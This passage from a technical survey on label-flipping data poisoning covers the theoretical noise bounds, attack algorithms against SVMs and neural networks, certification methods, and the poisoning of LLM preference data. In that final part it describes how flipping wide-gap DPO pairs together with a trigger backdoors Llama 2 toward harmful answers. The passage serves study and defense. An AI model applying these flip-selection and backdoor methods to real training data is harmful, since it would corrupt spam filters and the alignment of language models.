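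Blanc and colleagues also identify a group of learners for which the gap shrinks back to a factor of two. These learners ignore contradictory pairs, so their output stays the same if someone adds a message to the data twice, once under each label. If such a learner is efficient and tolerates malicious noise at rate η, then an efficient learner can tolerate nasty noise at rate cη, for any constant c below one half, with almost the same error. The factor of two arises because a malicious attacker needs two examples to imitate one nasty replacement, one to cancel the genuine example and one to stand in for the false one. If one-way functions exist, no general conversion can improve on this factor.

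The averaging learner belongs to this group because the two copies contribute x and −x to its sum. So does any learner whose loss adds up to the same constant over the two labels, which is the condition for tolerating random flips. Least squares does not, because its loss on a contradictory pair is (1 − m)² + (1 + m)² = 2 + 2m², which penalizes large weights.

### What well-separated data buys the learner

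Kearns and Li's limit holds without assumptions about the data, so the attacker can use whichever distribution is hardest for the learner. When the data are well separated, there are fewer rival classifiers that the attacker can steer the learner toward.

Suppose the mail consists of 64 equally common clusters, each log-concave, and no message lies within a distance γ of the true boundary. A log-concave cluster has no gaps, so it must lie entirely on one side of this empty strip. Another classifier with an empty strip around its boundary can therefore disagree with the true one only on whole clusters, each 1.6% of the mail. To make the two indistinguishable, a malicious attacker needs a corruption rate of at least 1/65, or about 1.5%. Li proves more generally that, at corruption rate η, the two-classifier argument requires at least (1 − η)/η clusters.

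Below that rate, the argument no longer rules out a learner that reaches any target error it likes. Shen gives an efficient algorithm that does this at a constant noise rate, meaning one that does not have to fall along with ε. Shen's comparison with earlier results shows what each assumption contributes (d is the number of inputs):

| Assumed about the genuine data | Malicious noise rate that an efficient algorithm tolerates |
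| --- | --- |
| Nothing | order of ε/d |
| Margin of at least γ | order of εγ√log(1/γ) |
| Log-concave, equally spread in all directions | order of ε |
| Margin and log-concave clusters, plain hinge loss | order of γ |
| Margin and log-concave clusters, reweighted hinge loss | constant |

A margin alone gives the usual methods little protection. Long and Servedio showed in 2011 that with only a margin γ, an algorithm that minimises a convex loss tolerates a corruption rate of order εγ at most. The clusters matter because they put many genuine examples close together.

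Shen's algorithm limits the pull of remote planted examples by giving every example a weight between 0 and 1, chosen so that the weighted data are not too spread out in any direction. It then minimises the hinge loss with those weights. At the minimum, all the pulls balance. If the classifier got a typical genuine message wrong, the many genuine messages at nearly the same signed distance from its boundary would all pull it towards the correct answer, and the planted examples could not balance them because the weights limit their total pull.

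An attacker who only flips labels can't plant remote inputs. According to Shen, Talwar proved in 2020 that the plain hinge loss withstands a constant rate of label flips under the same two conditions, even when the attacker chooses which labels to flip. So on such data, flipping the labels of far examples does little harm even to a convex loss, provided the flips are few enough.

Shen's proof requires severe conditions, however. It covers noise rates only up to 2⁻³², about one example in four billion. It also requires a margin of at least 16 log(2/ε)/√d for a target error ε, while the standard deviation inside a cluster is at most 1/√d in any direction. If the target error is 1%, every genuine example must therefore lie at least 85 standard deviations from the true boundary. Shen made little effort to optimise the constants, but says this approach cannot raise the tolerable noise rate anywhere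 near one half.

Li traces these restrictions to the method. Shen's weights depend on the spread of the data, so the attacker can hide corrupted examples where genuine ones are already spread out. Let σ² be the variance the method allows, and suppose 2% of the genuine data sits in two small clusters at distance 10σ from the centre. An attacker with a corruption rate of 1% adds examples at the same two places. These contribute 0.01 × (10σ)² = σ² to the variance, which is allowed, but their pull is ten times what it would be at distance σ. A weighting that does not use the labels cannot separate them from the genuine examples beside them, and on average they keep at least a third of their weight.

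Checking the fourth power of the distances would expose this attack, since the corrupted examples contribute 100σ⁴. In general, checking higher powers raises the noise rate that the method tolerates, up to a ceiling set by how densely the genuine data are packed, but the running time grows quickly with the power. Li's other barrier is that the method needs either higher powers or a wider margin to reach a smaller target error. An operator who can't widen the margin must therefore accept a longer running time. Both barriers apply to methods that check the data only through such powers, and a different kind of algorithm might avoid them.

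One of Li's limits does apply to every learner. With about 1/η clusters, the attacker can again find two classifiers and make them indistinguishable to the learner, so no algorithm can guarantee an error below η/(2(1 − η)). Blanc found the same value for randomised classifiers without a margin. Separation therefore protects a learner when the data form a few large clusters, each too big for the attacker to outvote. It gives much less protection to a filter whose mail falls into thousands of small, distinct campaigns.

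### Guarantees and actual damage

Worst-case proofs don't estimate how much damage a particular attack does to a particular trained model. In an impossibility proof, the theorist picks the data, the correct classifier and the attack to suit one another. A guarantee has to cover the most harmful attack within the budget, and most attacks do less damage. For instance, far flips with a 10% budget caused the averaging learner no error on unlimited Gaussian data.

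Also, the 2η guarantee covers the counting learner but not the convex-loss learners used in practice, whose error can exceed 2η by an amount that depends on the data and on the penalty on the weights. Kearns and Li's attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the correct classifier and the learner's internal state, whereas a spammer with a few hundred accounts mostly has to guess. To measure the effect of 500 specific false reports on a given filter, an operator has to train the filter with and without them and compare the errors.

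## Attack experiments on linear and kernel classifiers

Most experiments that train a classifier with and without chosen label flips use the support vector machine (SVM). An SVM minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on the length of its weights, and a setting C determines how much the loss counts against the penalty. Training gives each example i an influence αᵢ between 0 and C. The machine then classifies a new message x by the sign of

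f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b,

where b is a constant and the kernel k measures how similar two messages are. With the linear kernel, k(x, x′) = x·x′, the machine is an ordinary linear classifier. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), equals 1 for identical messages and falls towards 0 as they move apart, which lets the boundary curve. Examples that the machine classifies correctly with room to spare have α = 0, and deleting them would leave the machine unchanged. The rest are its support vectors.

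*Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) is an early study of label attacks on SVMs, motivated partly by spam filtering. It proposes a correction to the kernel values meant to make the SVM more robust. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) reports that the study tested both random and chosen label flips, and that the chosen flips damaged even robustly trained learners.

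### Far, near and random flips compared

*Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012) compares four ways of choosing which labels to flip. The attacker can flip labels at random, start with the examples nearest the decision boundary, start with the farthest, or use an optimised method called ALFA. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert liken the nearest-first attacker to a thoughtless labeller who errs on hard cases, and the farthest-first attacker to a malicious one who mislabels easy cases. The attacker measures distance from the boundary of a support vector machine trained on the clean labels, because it can't see the true boundary.

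They used ten public data sets, with 200 training and 800 test examples from each, and repeated every experiment 60 times. One of their measures is the share of training labels an attacker must flip before the test error reaches 50%, which is no better than guessing. Averaged over the ten data sets, the shares were:

| Kernel | Random | Nearest first | Farthest first | ALFA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
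| Linear | 41.6% | 70.8% | 27.5% | 27.3% |
| RBF | 26.9% | 62.9% | 17.2% | 11.0% |

The first three linear figures are close to the shares that cancelled the averaging learner's signal on Gaussian data (50%, 76.1% and 23.9%). On a linear machine, flipping the farthest examples did as well as the optimised attack. The paper states that ALFA needs fewer flips than the other strategies with both kernels, but with the linear kernel, farthest-first flipping needed fewer on four of the ten data sets and tied on a fifth.

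Under the RBF kernel, farthest-first needed about a third fewer flips than random flipping, the same advantage it had on linear machines. ALFA needed about a third fewer flips than farthest-first. In these experiments, flipping far points therefore still worked against a curved boundary, but an attacker who optimised the choice of flips could do considerably better.

Some of the RBF machines were probably poor even before the attack. On one data set with 100 training examples, two or three random flips raised the error to 50%, which suggests that the machine trained on clean labels was barely better than guessing. The RBF figures also depend on sample size. ALFA needed to flip 8.0% of the labels on average with 100 training examples and 12.6% with 300. For linear machines, the percentage fell slightly, from 29.5% to 26.0%.

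### The attacker's two-level problem

In 2015 a larger group, Xiao and colleagues, set out the attacker's problem in general form and added new attacks. Let y be the correct labels of n training examples and z the labels after the attack. The attacker wants to

- maximise the error of f_z on correctly labelled data,
- where f_z is the machine that the learner gets by training on z,
- and z differs from y in at most L places.

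The problem has two levels because the attacker's score depends on the result of another optimisation, the learner's training. The attacker doesn't know the full data distribution, so he replaces the true error with the hinge loss of f_z on the training inputs with their original labels, plus the usual penalty on the weights.

Like the counting learner's search, this problem is NP-hard. It is hard because each flip changes the trained classifier, and so changes how much damage the other flips do. Two flips that have no effect separately may move the boundary together, and two that are damaging separately may cancel out. If each flip did a fixed amount of damage, the attacker could sort the examples by damage and flip the top L, however many combinations there were. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tried an exhaustive search for the best 20 flips among 300 examples, a total of more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations,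 and stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation.

Xiao and colleagues therefore use four approximations.

**alfa** is a revised form of the 2012 attack. It looks for labels that the machine trained on clean data fits badly but a new machine could fit well. It lists every example twice, once under each label, and gives the flipped copy a weight q between 0 and 1 rather than a yes-or-no choice. It then alternates between two easy problems, choosing the best weights for a fixed machine and training the best machine for fixed weights. When neither changes any more, it flips the labels of the L examples with the largest q. In the 2012 experiments this took 5 to 10 rounds, or about three seconds for 300 examples.

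The first round of alfa is a farthest-first attack. The algorithm starts with the new machine's losses set to zero, so it ranks examples by how much higher the clean machine's loss is on the wrong label than on the right one. For the hinge loss, this difference is 2m when the margin m is between −1 and 1, and 1 + m when m is greater than 1, so it grows with the margin. Later rounds replace flips of far examples that the retrained machine can't fit. On linear machines, the first round apparently left little to improve, which would explain why the two attacks performed about equally in 2012.

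**alfa-cr** lets labels take values between the two classes during the search. The attacker computes how a tiny change in each label would alter the trained SVM, assuming the set of support vectors stays the same, and moves all the labels a small step in the direction that raises the attack objective. The attacker then retrains the SVM and repeats the process. At regular intervals, the attacker raises the number of actual flips allowed by one and flips the labels that have moved farthest from their original values.

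**alfa-tilt** modifies the attack of Biggio and colleagues. It aims to turn the machine's boundary through the largest possible angle, which is related to the error if the data are spread evenly. (The printed formula maximises the cosine of that angle, which would give the smallest turn, but the text makes the intention clear.) Each example gets the score

v = α/C − 0.1 s − 0.1 q,

and the attacker flips the L examples with the lowest scores. Here s is the example's margin on the clean machine and q is its margin on a randomly drawn one, both scaled so that the largest value is 1. The attacker repeats this with many random machines and keeps the set of flips that turns the boundary most.

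The α/C term is meant to steer the attack towards reliably classified points. A support vector with maximum influence starts with a score of 1, which the other two terms can rarely offset, so the attacker normally uses up the examples with α = 0 first. Xiao and colleagues reason that a reliably classified example is likely to become a support vector once it is mislabelled, and will then shift the boundary towards it.

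The q term supplies the direction, much as displacement along the boundary did in the exact ranking for the averaging learner. For instance, an example with α = 0 that is at the maximum distance (s = 1) but on the unhelpful side of the random boundary (q = −0.5) scores −0.05. Another with α = 0 that is much closer (s = 0.3) but far on the helpful side (q = 0.9) scores −0.12, so the attacker flips its label first.

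**Correlated clusters** comes closest to testing the damage directly. It starts with random single label flips, retrains the classifier after each candidate change, and measures the errors on the original labels. It then grows the sets of flips that work best, discards the worst set whenever a new one joins, and undoes a flip when a set gets too large. This finds combinations of flips that do harm only together, but the repeated training makes it much slower than alfa or alfa-tilt.

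### What the 2015 experiments found

The first experiments used artificial two-dimensional data, with 200 training examples and 800 test examples. A straight line separates the classes in one data set and a parabola separates them in the other. Each attack flipped 20 of the 200 training labels. The optimised attacks generally caused more errors than the random, nearest-first and farthest-first ones, even though the random attack was the best of ten attempts and so somewhat stronger than chance. The clearest case was an SVM with an RBF kernel on the parabolic data, where the best attack, correlated clusters, raised the error from 2.5% to 21.75%.

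The main tests used five real data sets, with 500 training and 500 test examples from each. C and γ were chosen by cross-validation, which compares settings on held-out data. With 20% of the labels flipped, the four optimised attacks raised the error to nearly 50%, while farthest-first, nearest-first and random flips barely reached 30%. Correlated clusters did particularly well against RBF machines on two data sets. On two others, alfa and alfa-tilt achieved similar results with far less computation.

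Xiao and colleagues report that farthest-first, which targets easy examples, did rather well against linear SVMs but was not very effective against RBF SVMs. They conclude that flips far from the boundary may not generally affect non-linear SVMs. Three of their five linear SVMs had C below 0.1, which penalizes the weights heavily. Such a penalty brings an SVM closer to the averaging learner, whose signal falls most when the flipped examples are far from the boundary.

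Nearest-first's poor performance is consistent with the proofs that near flips are efficient against a counting learner. The attack in those proofs concentrates its flips between the true boundary and one rival boundary, whereas nearest-first flips examples on both sides of the true boundary, and their effects largely cancel. Nearest-first is therefore a weak version of a near attack because it lacks a direction, as does farthest-first among far attacks.

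### Why a local kernel confines a distant flip

In the formula for f(x), each training example shifts the prediction by α times its similarity to the message being classified. If the machine can't fit a flipped example, that example's α is at its maximum, C. Suppose three messages lie on a line perpendicular to the boundary: a test message at distance 0.5, a flipped borderline message at 0.6 and a flipped blatant scam at 4.

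Under the linear kernel, the blatant scam contributes 4 × 0.5 × C = 2C to the wrong answer, and the borderline message only 0.3C. The blatant scam is 3.5 away from the test message, so under an RBF kernel with γ = 0.5 it contributes only 0.002C, while the borderline message contributes 0.995C. Flipping the label of a distant example therefore has more influence on all predictions under a linear kernel, whereas the RBF kernel limits the effect of each flip to nearby messages.

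"Far from the boundary" also means something different for an RBF machine. An example is far from the boundary when its value of f is large, which happens when many similar training examples have the same label. A message that resembles no other training example has an f close to b, so it can count as near the boundary. A farthest-first attacker therefore flips labels in the middle of dense groups, where correctly labelled neighbours surround each flipped example.

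The number of flips a group can withstand is easiest to see when C is small. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) computes the exact number of flips that a single prediction can withstand. An earlier exact method could handle only a few hundred training examples, but when C is small enough, the machine's prediction reduces to a sum of the training labels, each weighted by how similar its example is to the message. The attacker's best plan against one message is then to flip labels that support the current answer, starting with those of the most similar examples.

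Suppose the training data contains 30 near-copies of a pill advertisement, each labeled "spam" and each with similarity 0.9 to it. Their similarities add up to 27, and each flipped label subtracts 1.8 from that total, so the attacker needs 16 flips to change the prediction. A borderline message with six similar spam messages and four similar good ones has a total of only 1.8, so two flips are enough. Flipping the labels of 100 messages at distance 4 would change either total by less than 0.07.

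Under a local kernel, a few near flips are therefore enough to change the answer, but each small group of them changes it for only a few messages. In the dense group, it takes 16 flips, but they change the answer for a whole campaign. A farthest-first attacker with a large budget may flip enough labels in one group to outweigh the rest, which could be why far flips did some damage to RBF machines in 2012. Optimised attacks can concentrate their flips where there are just enough of them to change the answer.

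This also explains a result that surprised Xiao and colleagues. Earlier theory had recommended bounded kernels such as the RBF because they limit the influence of any single example. That limit protects against an attacker who moves inputs far away, which an attacker who only flips labels cannot do. Xiao and colleagues found that a curved boundary can even make the classifier more vulnerable, since well-chosen flips can bend it.

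### Later tests with the same attacks

The 2015 result on far flips has not held in every later experiment. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues, 2020) studied SVMs whose training is split among several computers, and reused five of the attacks on SVMs with an RBF kernel. It used four data sets from the 2015 experiments and added MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and a simulated radio network (OMNeT) in which the SVM has to identify malicious transmitters. The table shows how many percentage points the error of an undefended SVM rises when the share of flipped labels goes from 0 to 30%.

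| Data set | γ | Random | Nearest | Farthest | alfa | alfa-tilt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.020 | at most 1 | 18 | 30 | 28 | 33 |
| Acoustic | 0.008 | 5 | 3 | 29 | 29 | 35 |
| Ijcnn1 | 0.12 | 16 | 8 | 48 | 40 | 39 |
| Seismic | 0.008 | 10 | 1.4 | 27 | 24 | 33 |
| Splice | 0.008 | 18 | 12 | 34 | 28 | 27 |
| OMNeT | 0.79 | 6 | 13 | 13 | 34 | 35 |

Farthest-first did at least as much damage as alfa on five of the six data sets. One possible reason is that some of these kernels are hardly local. Weerasinghe and colleagues used γ = 0.008 on the seismic data, where the 2015 experiments had used 0.25. At 0.25, similarity falls to one half at a distance of about 1.7, and at 0.008 it does so only at about 9. A kernel that wide behaves much like a linear one over most of the data. The exception fits this explanation, because on the radio data γ was 0.79 and far flips did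 less than half the damage of alfa. (Values of γ are only roughly comparable between data sets, since the inputs have different scales.)

Kernel width can't explain all of the results. On Ijcnn1 both groups used 500 training examples, C = 64 and γ = 0.12, but in 2020 farthest-first was the most damaging attack. The larger budget, 30% instead of 20%, may account for some of this. A local kernel can apparently reduce the damage from flipping labels far from the boundary, but not reliably.

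In the figures of Weerasinghe and colleagues, random flips had less effect than nearest-first flips on MNIST and the radio data, although they write that nearest-first had the least effect in every test. They also tried the kernel correction of Biggio and colleagues, which assumes that every label flips with the same probability. Averaged over all flip rates, it gave a higher error than no defence in 16 of the 18 combinations of data set and simple attack (random, nearest-first or farthest-first).

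More recently, Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) argued in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* for flipping the labels of support vectors, on the grounds that flips far from the boundary are easy to spot and that SVMs tolerate such outliers well. The attacker in their training method ranks examples by α and flips a random selection from the top of the list. Alfa-tilt leaves these examples until last.

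A reliably classified example has no influence before the flip, so flipping it only adds a pull in the wrong direction. A support vector at full influence already pulls in the right direction, so flipping it removes that pull and adds the opposite one, which doubles the change. In a linear machine, a far example can offset this advantage because it has greater length. Under the RBF kernel, every example has length 1, because k(x, x) = 1, so the support vector keeps its advantage. This argument covers only the immediate effect of a flip, before retraining changes the other examples' influence, but it agrees with the difference between the kernels found in 2015. For linear machines, the success of farthest-first in 2012 and 2015 counts against Bal and colleagues' claim.

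No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the comparison of far and near flips. Recent experiments mostly measure the effect of flipping labels in bulk, and their results vary widely. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) found that flipping 5% of the labels on MNIST lowered accuracy by 2.75 percentage points for a linear SVM and 0.55 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025), an SVM's accuracy barely changed until more than 60% of the labels were wrong. Random flips can produce this result when there are many classes, because the correct label can remain the most common even when most labels are wrong.

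### How far the results carry over

Most of the attack comparisons use between 100 and 500 training examples, and Weerasinghe and colleagues say that the attacks take too much computation to run on larger data sets. Such small samples may exaggerate the harm from far flips on linear machines. On the Gaussian data, flipping the farthest 10% raised the averaging learner's error only when the sample was limited.

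The optimised attacks also assume that the attacker knows the training data and the machine's settings, though this knowledge is not always necessary. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* cites work from 2017 in which optimised flips succeeded against linear models that the attacker could not inspect. Farthest-first needs much less information than alfa. A spammer can guess, without seeing the training set, which messages a filter will score as obvious spam, so against a linear filter he could get most of the benefit of an optimised attack this way.

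Xiao, Xiao and Eckert's formulation allows a separate cost for flipping each label, but their experiments set every cost to 1. A false report on an obvious scam is more likely to attract attention, and *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* relies on far flips standing out from their neighbours. In the 2012 figures, random flipping needed about one and a half times as many labels as farthest-first to reduce the filter to guessing, with either kernel. If a far flip costs the attacker more than about one and a half times as much as a random one, in lost accounts or discarded reports, random flipping achieves the same result at a lower total cost.

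## Attack experiments on neural networks and preference data

A flipped label on a blatant scam keeps influencing a linear filter because no straight boundary can classify that scam as good mail and similar ones as spam. A large neural network, which passes its input through several layers of adjustable weights, can bend its boundary around a single example, which researchers call memorisation. Once it has done so, the wrong label no longer adds to the training error, and its influence almost disappears.

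Zhao and colleagues describe experiments in which networks overfitted randomly corrupted labels, and conclude that deep networks are highly susceptible to label flipping. The overfitting alone doesn't show this, because a network may reproduce a wrong label on one training message and still classify every other message correctly.

### What a memorised label does to its neighbours

For very wide networks, we can calculate how far a wrong label spreads. A training step that suits one example also shifts the output on others, and the shift is large when both outputs respond to the weights in a similar way. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures this similarity:

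Q(x, x′) = E[∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)].

Here ∇f(x) lists how much the output on x changes per unit change in each weight, and E averages over random starting weights. In the limit of infinite width, training a network is equivalent to training a kernel method with Q as its kernel. With the hinge loss and a penalty on the last layer's weights, that method is an SVM. With the squared loss, it is kernel regression, whose output on a message t is a weighted sum of the training labels. The weights are

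(Q_train + λI)⁻¹ Q_t,

where Q_train holds the similarities among the training messages, Q_t holds their similarities to t, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

We can apply this to the 30 near-copies of a pill advertisement. Any two of them have a similarity of 0.9, and none is similar to other mail. Spam is labeled +1 and good mail −1.

| Labels flipped to "good" | Flipped message, λ = 0 | New near-copy, λ = 0 | Flipped message, λ = 1 | New near-copy, λ = 1 |
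| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of the 30 | −1 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 16 of the 30 | −1 | −0.07 | −0.15 | −0.06 |
| A message with no near-copies | −1 | −0.90 | −0.50 | −0.45 |

Without a penalty, the network memorises every label, including the wrong one. With a penalty of λ = 1, it classifies even the flipped advertisement as spam. The output on a new copy is almost the same in both cases, so memorising a wrong label does little harm by itself. As with the SVM, the attacker needs to flip more than half of the group. If a message has no near-copies, however, a single flip determines how the network classifies anything that resembles it.

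An easy example usually has many correctly labelled neighbours, so flipping its label alone has little effect, much as it did under a narrow RBF kernel. An attacker has to coordinate multiple flips to damage this kind of network.

### Finding the worst set of flips

A certificate against label poisoning is a proof that no set of at most r flips can change a given prediction. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, derived the first exact certificate for neural networks. An exact certificate gives the true limit instead of a cautious underestimate. The obstacle is again the attacker's two-level problem. Their method has four steps:

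1. Replace the wide network by an SVM with the NTK as its kernel.
2. Write down the conditions that the influences α of a trained SVM must satisfy. The training problem is convex, so any α that meets them is a solution, and the conditions can take the place of training.
3. Turn each label into a yes-or-no variable, allow at most r changes, and rewrite all products of variables as linear constraints.
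4. Have a solver find the labels and influences that push the output furthest towards the wrong class. If the output still keeps its sign, no attack within the budget can change the prediction.

A collective version looks for the one set of flips that changes the most predictions at once. Sabanayagam and colleagues applied both versions mainly to graph networks, which classify an item partly by the items linked to it. They trained the networks on 20 labelled items from a two-class version of Cora-ML, a standard benchmark. The worst single flip changed about 14% of predictions for a standard graph network and 34% for an ordinary network that ignored the links.

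An attacker could change any single prediction by flipping four labels, but no set of four flips changed as many as 60% of the predictions. The most damaging flips therefore differ from one prediction to another. For several of the networks, a fifth flip did little or no further damage. Sabanayagam and colleagues observed such plateaus on most of their data sets and could not explain them.

The solver's work can grow exponentially with the number of labels. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) puts the practical limit at 20 to 40 labels. Mohgaonkar and colleagues avoid the search by making C small enough that an SVM's prediction reduces to a similarity-weighted sum of the training labels. This holds if, for every training example, the absolute values of its similarities to the whole training set add up to no more than 1/C. The wide network then becomes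 an averaging learner that uses the NTK in place of the ordinary inner product.

With two classes, the most damaging label flips therefore depend on how similar a training example is to the message under attack, not on the network's confidence in that example. These flips differ from one message to the next, so an attacker who wants to damage many predictions needs to flip labels that rank highly for many messages, such as the labels of examples in the middle of a large campaign.

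On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this method certified some predictions against up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training labels. An earlier method, which splits the data among many networks and has them vote so that each flip affects only one network, certified none beyond 500. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that splitting the data too finely can reduce robustness. In one setting, half of the correctly classified test images withstood at least 219 flips with 10 networks, but only 173 with 1,000 networks. A network trained on a thousandth of the data has few similar, correctly labelled images to outweigh a wrong label.

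These guarantees are exact only at infinite width. The NTK is also fixed before training starts, so in this theory labels can't change which examples count as similar. In the image experiments, a separate method extracted the features beforehand without using any labels. An ordinary network learns its features from the labels, so flipped labels might distort those features in ways the certificate doesn't cover.

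### Choosing new flips in every round

*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* tests an attacker who sees the current weights and chooses new flips in each round of training. The attacker's selection rule comes from softmax regression, which keeps one list of weights per class and converts the outputs into probabilities. An example x labelled y contributes (p − 1)x to the gradient for class y and p·x to the gradient for every other class, where p is the predicted probability of the respective class. Relabelling the example as class c adds x to the gradient for y and subtracts x from the gradient for c. These changes don't depend on p, so a flip shifts the gradient by the same amount regardless of the model's confidence.

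Let g_y and g_c be the gradients for the two classes with correct labels. An attacker who wants to oppose honest training scores each possible flip by

Γ = (g_c − g_y) · x.

For each example he controls, the attacker finds the class with the highest score. He then flips the labels of the examples with the largest positive scores until his budget runs out. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that this is the best choice for a single step when the learner averages the gradients, though not necessarily for the whole training run.

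By the formula, the rule favours easy examples in the first round if training starts with all weights at zero. The honest gradient then comes from the class averages, and Γ ranks examples by their margin on the averaging learner, so the first round is a farthest-first attack. Later, most of the honest gradient comes from examples the model still gets wrong or is unsure about. The attacker then flips examples that point in the direction the model still has to learn, which need not be easy ones.

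The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10. For both softmax regression and a two-layer network, the attack generally reduced accuracy more than the same number of random flips, and flipping 5% of the labels was enough to lower accuracy. For the same total number of flips, an attacker often did more harm by picking them from a large pool of examples than by flipping most of a small pool. Because every input was scaled to length 1, only direction affected how the attack ranked examples. Without scaling, long inputs can dominate the ranking, which, according to the paper, can narrow the attack's lead over random flipping.

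Memorisation does little to protect the network here because the attacker draws a new set of examples in each round. An example may have a wrong label in one round and its correct label in the next, so the network never receives a fixed set of wrong labels that it could fit and then ignore. A spammer whose false reports stay in a stored data set doesn't have this advantage, and he rarely knows the filter's current weights.

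### Concentrating flips on one class

Attackers who alter a stored data set can concentrate their label flips on one kind of example. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a small image-style network on about 9,600 recordings of vehicles at intersections in Melbourne. Cars made up 84.4% of the recordings and trucks only 2.7%. Dahme relabelled 48 randomly chosen training trucks (0.5% of the data) as cars. On average over three runs, the network then classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

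The budget of 48 labels is small relative to the whole data set, but it covered about 26% of the 182 trucks in the training set. The attack could also go unnoticed because trucks are such a small share of the data. Even if a network gets every truck wrong, its overall accuracy can fall by at most 2.7 percentage points, the share of trucks.

Other details of the study make the result doubtful. According to Dahme, the network trained on clean labels classified almost no trucks as cars. If it recognised them as trucks, misclassifying 95.7% of them should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points unless other classes improved, but the accuracy did not change. A network that always answered "car" would score 84.4%, so the clean network may have learned little about the rare classes. The study also lists 192 flipped trucks at its highest rate, which is more than the training set contained.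 Because the 48 trucks were chosen at random, the experiment can't show whether easy or hard trucks make better targets.

Another attack, FLIP, installs a backdoor by changing only labels. A backdoored model works normally until a trigger, such as a small pattern, appears in the input, and then it gives the answer the attacker chose. FLIP uses models called experts to estimate which wrong labels would steer training towards the backdoor. It then flips the labels of the examples for which a wrong class leads the correct one by the widest margin in those estimates.

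*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) found that in an attack meant to get trucks classified as deer, 1,297 of 1,500 label flips were on trucks, and 1,209 carried the label "deer". In an attack meant to get dogs classified as cats, 1,416 were on dogs, and all but one carried the label "cat". Most flips fell in one class in each attack, although nothing in the method forces them to.

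Random flips lack this coordination, and their effect varies by model. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* trained ten kinds of model on 8,054 malware samples from seven families and flipped between 10% and 100% of the labels within each family. A multilayer perceptron, a plain neural network, started at about 98% accuracy and tolerated the flips slightly better than an SVM at every rate. A random forest's accuracy fell almost linearly as the flip rate rose to 60%, and a convolutional network, the type usually used for images, did about as badly.

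Strong memorisation can produce such a straight line. If a model copies the label of the most similar training example, 30% wrong labels cause an error rate of about 30%. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memorisation, because the two networks received different inputs. The perceptron received weighted frequencies of program instructions, while the convolutional network received the first 4,096 instructions as a 64 × 64 image.

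### Preference labels

Developers often tune language models on preference data, which labellers create by reading a prompt with two answers and marking the better one. An attacker flips the label by marking the other. A pair is an easy example when one answer is much better than the other, such as a helpful answer next to an abusive one.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model R to score each answer. Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m = R(A) − R(B) is the reward gap. If A is the answer marked as preferred, training minimises the logistic loss with m in place of the margin, so flipping the pair raises its loss by exactly m. A second stage, usually using an algorithm called PPO, then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores.

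Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model. Its implicit reward for an answer is β ln(π/π₀), where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained and original models assign to the answer, and β is a constant. The gap is the implicit reward of the answer marked as preferred minus that of the other answer.

The immediate effect of a flip is the same size whatever the gap. A pair with a gap of 0 pulls with strength 0.5 in the right direction before the flip and 0.5 in the wrong direction after it. With a gap of 4, the strengths are 0.02 and 0.98. The change is 1 in both cases, as in softmax regression. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, use this property to attack log-linear DPO, in which each answer is a fixed list of features. There, the shift in the gradient from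 a flip depends only on the difference between the two answers' features. The attacker can look for the smallest set of pairs whose shifts add up to the change he needs, and success depends on the directions of those shifts.

The gap can still be useful to the attacker. In a log-linear model, it measures how far a pair's feature difference extends in the direction that training has moved the weights. Flipping the pairs with the widest gaps therefore undoes that training most directly, just as far flips remove the most signal from the averaging learner.

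### Wide-gap pairs as targets

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tested this choice of target. They trained a model with DPO on clean data, used it to compute the implicit reward gap for each of 42,537 pairs about harmless behaviour, and flipped the pairs with the largest gaps. In their main attack, they also added a trigger to the prompts of the flipped pairs. GPT-4 then rated, from 1 to 5, how harmful the poisoned model's answers were when the trigger was present. The table gives the ratings for Llama 2 7B after five passes through the data.

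| Share of pairs flipped | Random pairs | Widest gaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Flipping about 212 wide-gap pairs (0.5%) did as much harm as flipping 4% of pairs at random. When only 0.1% of pairs were flipped, the choice of pairs made no difference. The random column falls between 4% and 5%, so small differences in these ratings mean little. Picking pairs by gradient direction did more harm than picking them at random, but less than picking them by gap.

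Without a trigger, wide-gap flips still did better than random ones, but the attacker needed to flip 25% of the pairs to match the effect of flipping 50% at random. An attacker with a trigger needs far fewer flips, probably because the trigger occurs only in flipped pairs. No correctly labelled pair with the trigger contradicts them, whereas correct labels on similar prompts contradict flips made without a trigger. In these experiments, the absence of contradicting labels on similar prompts reduced the number of flips needed more than choosing wide gaps did.

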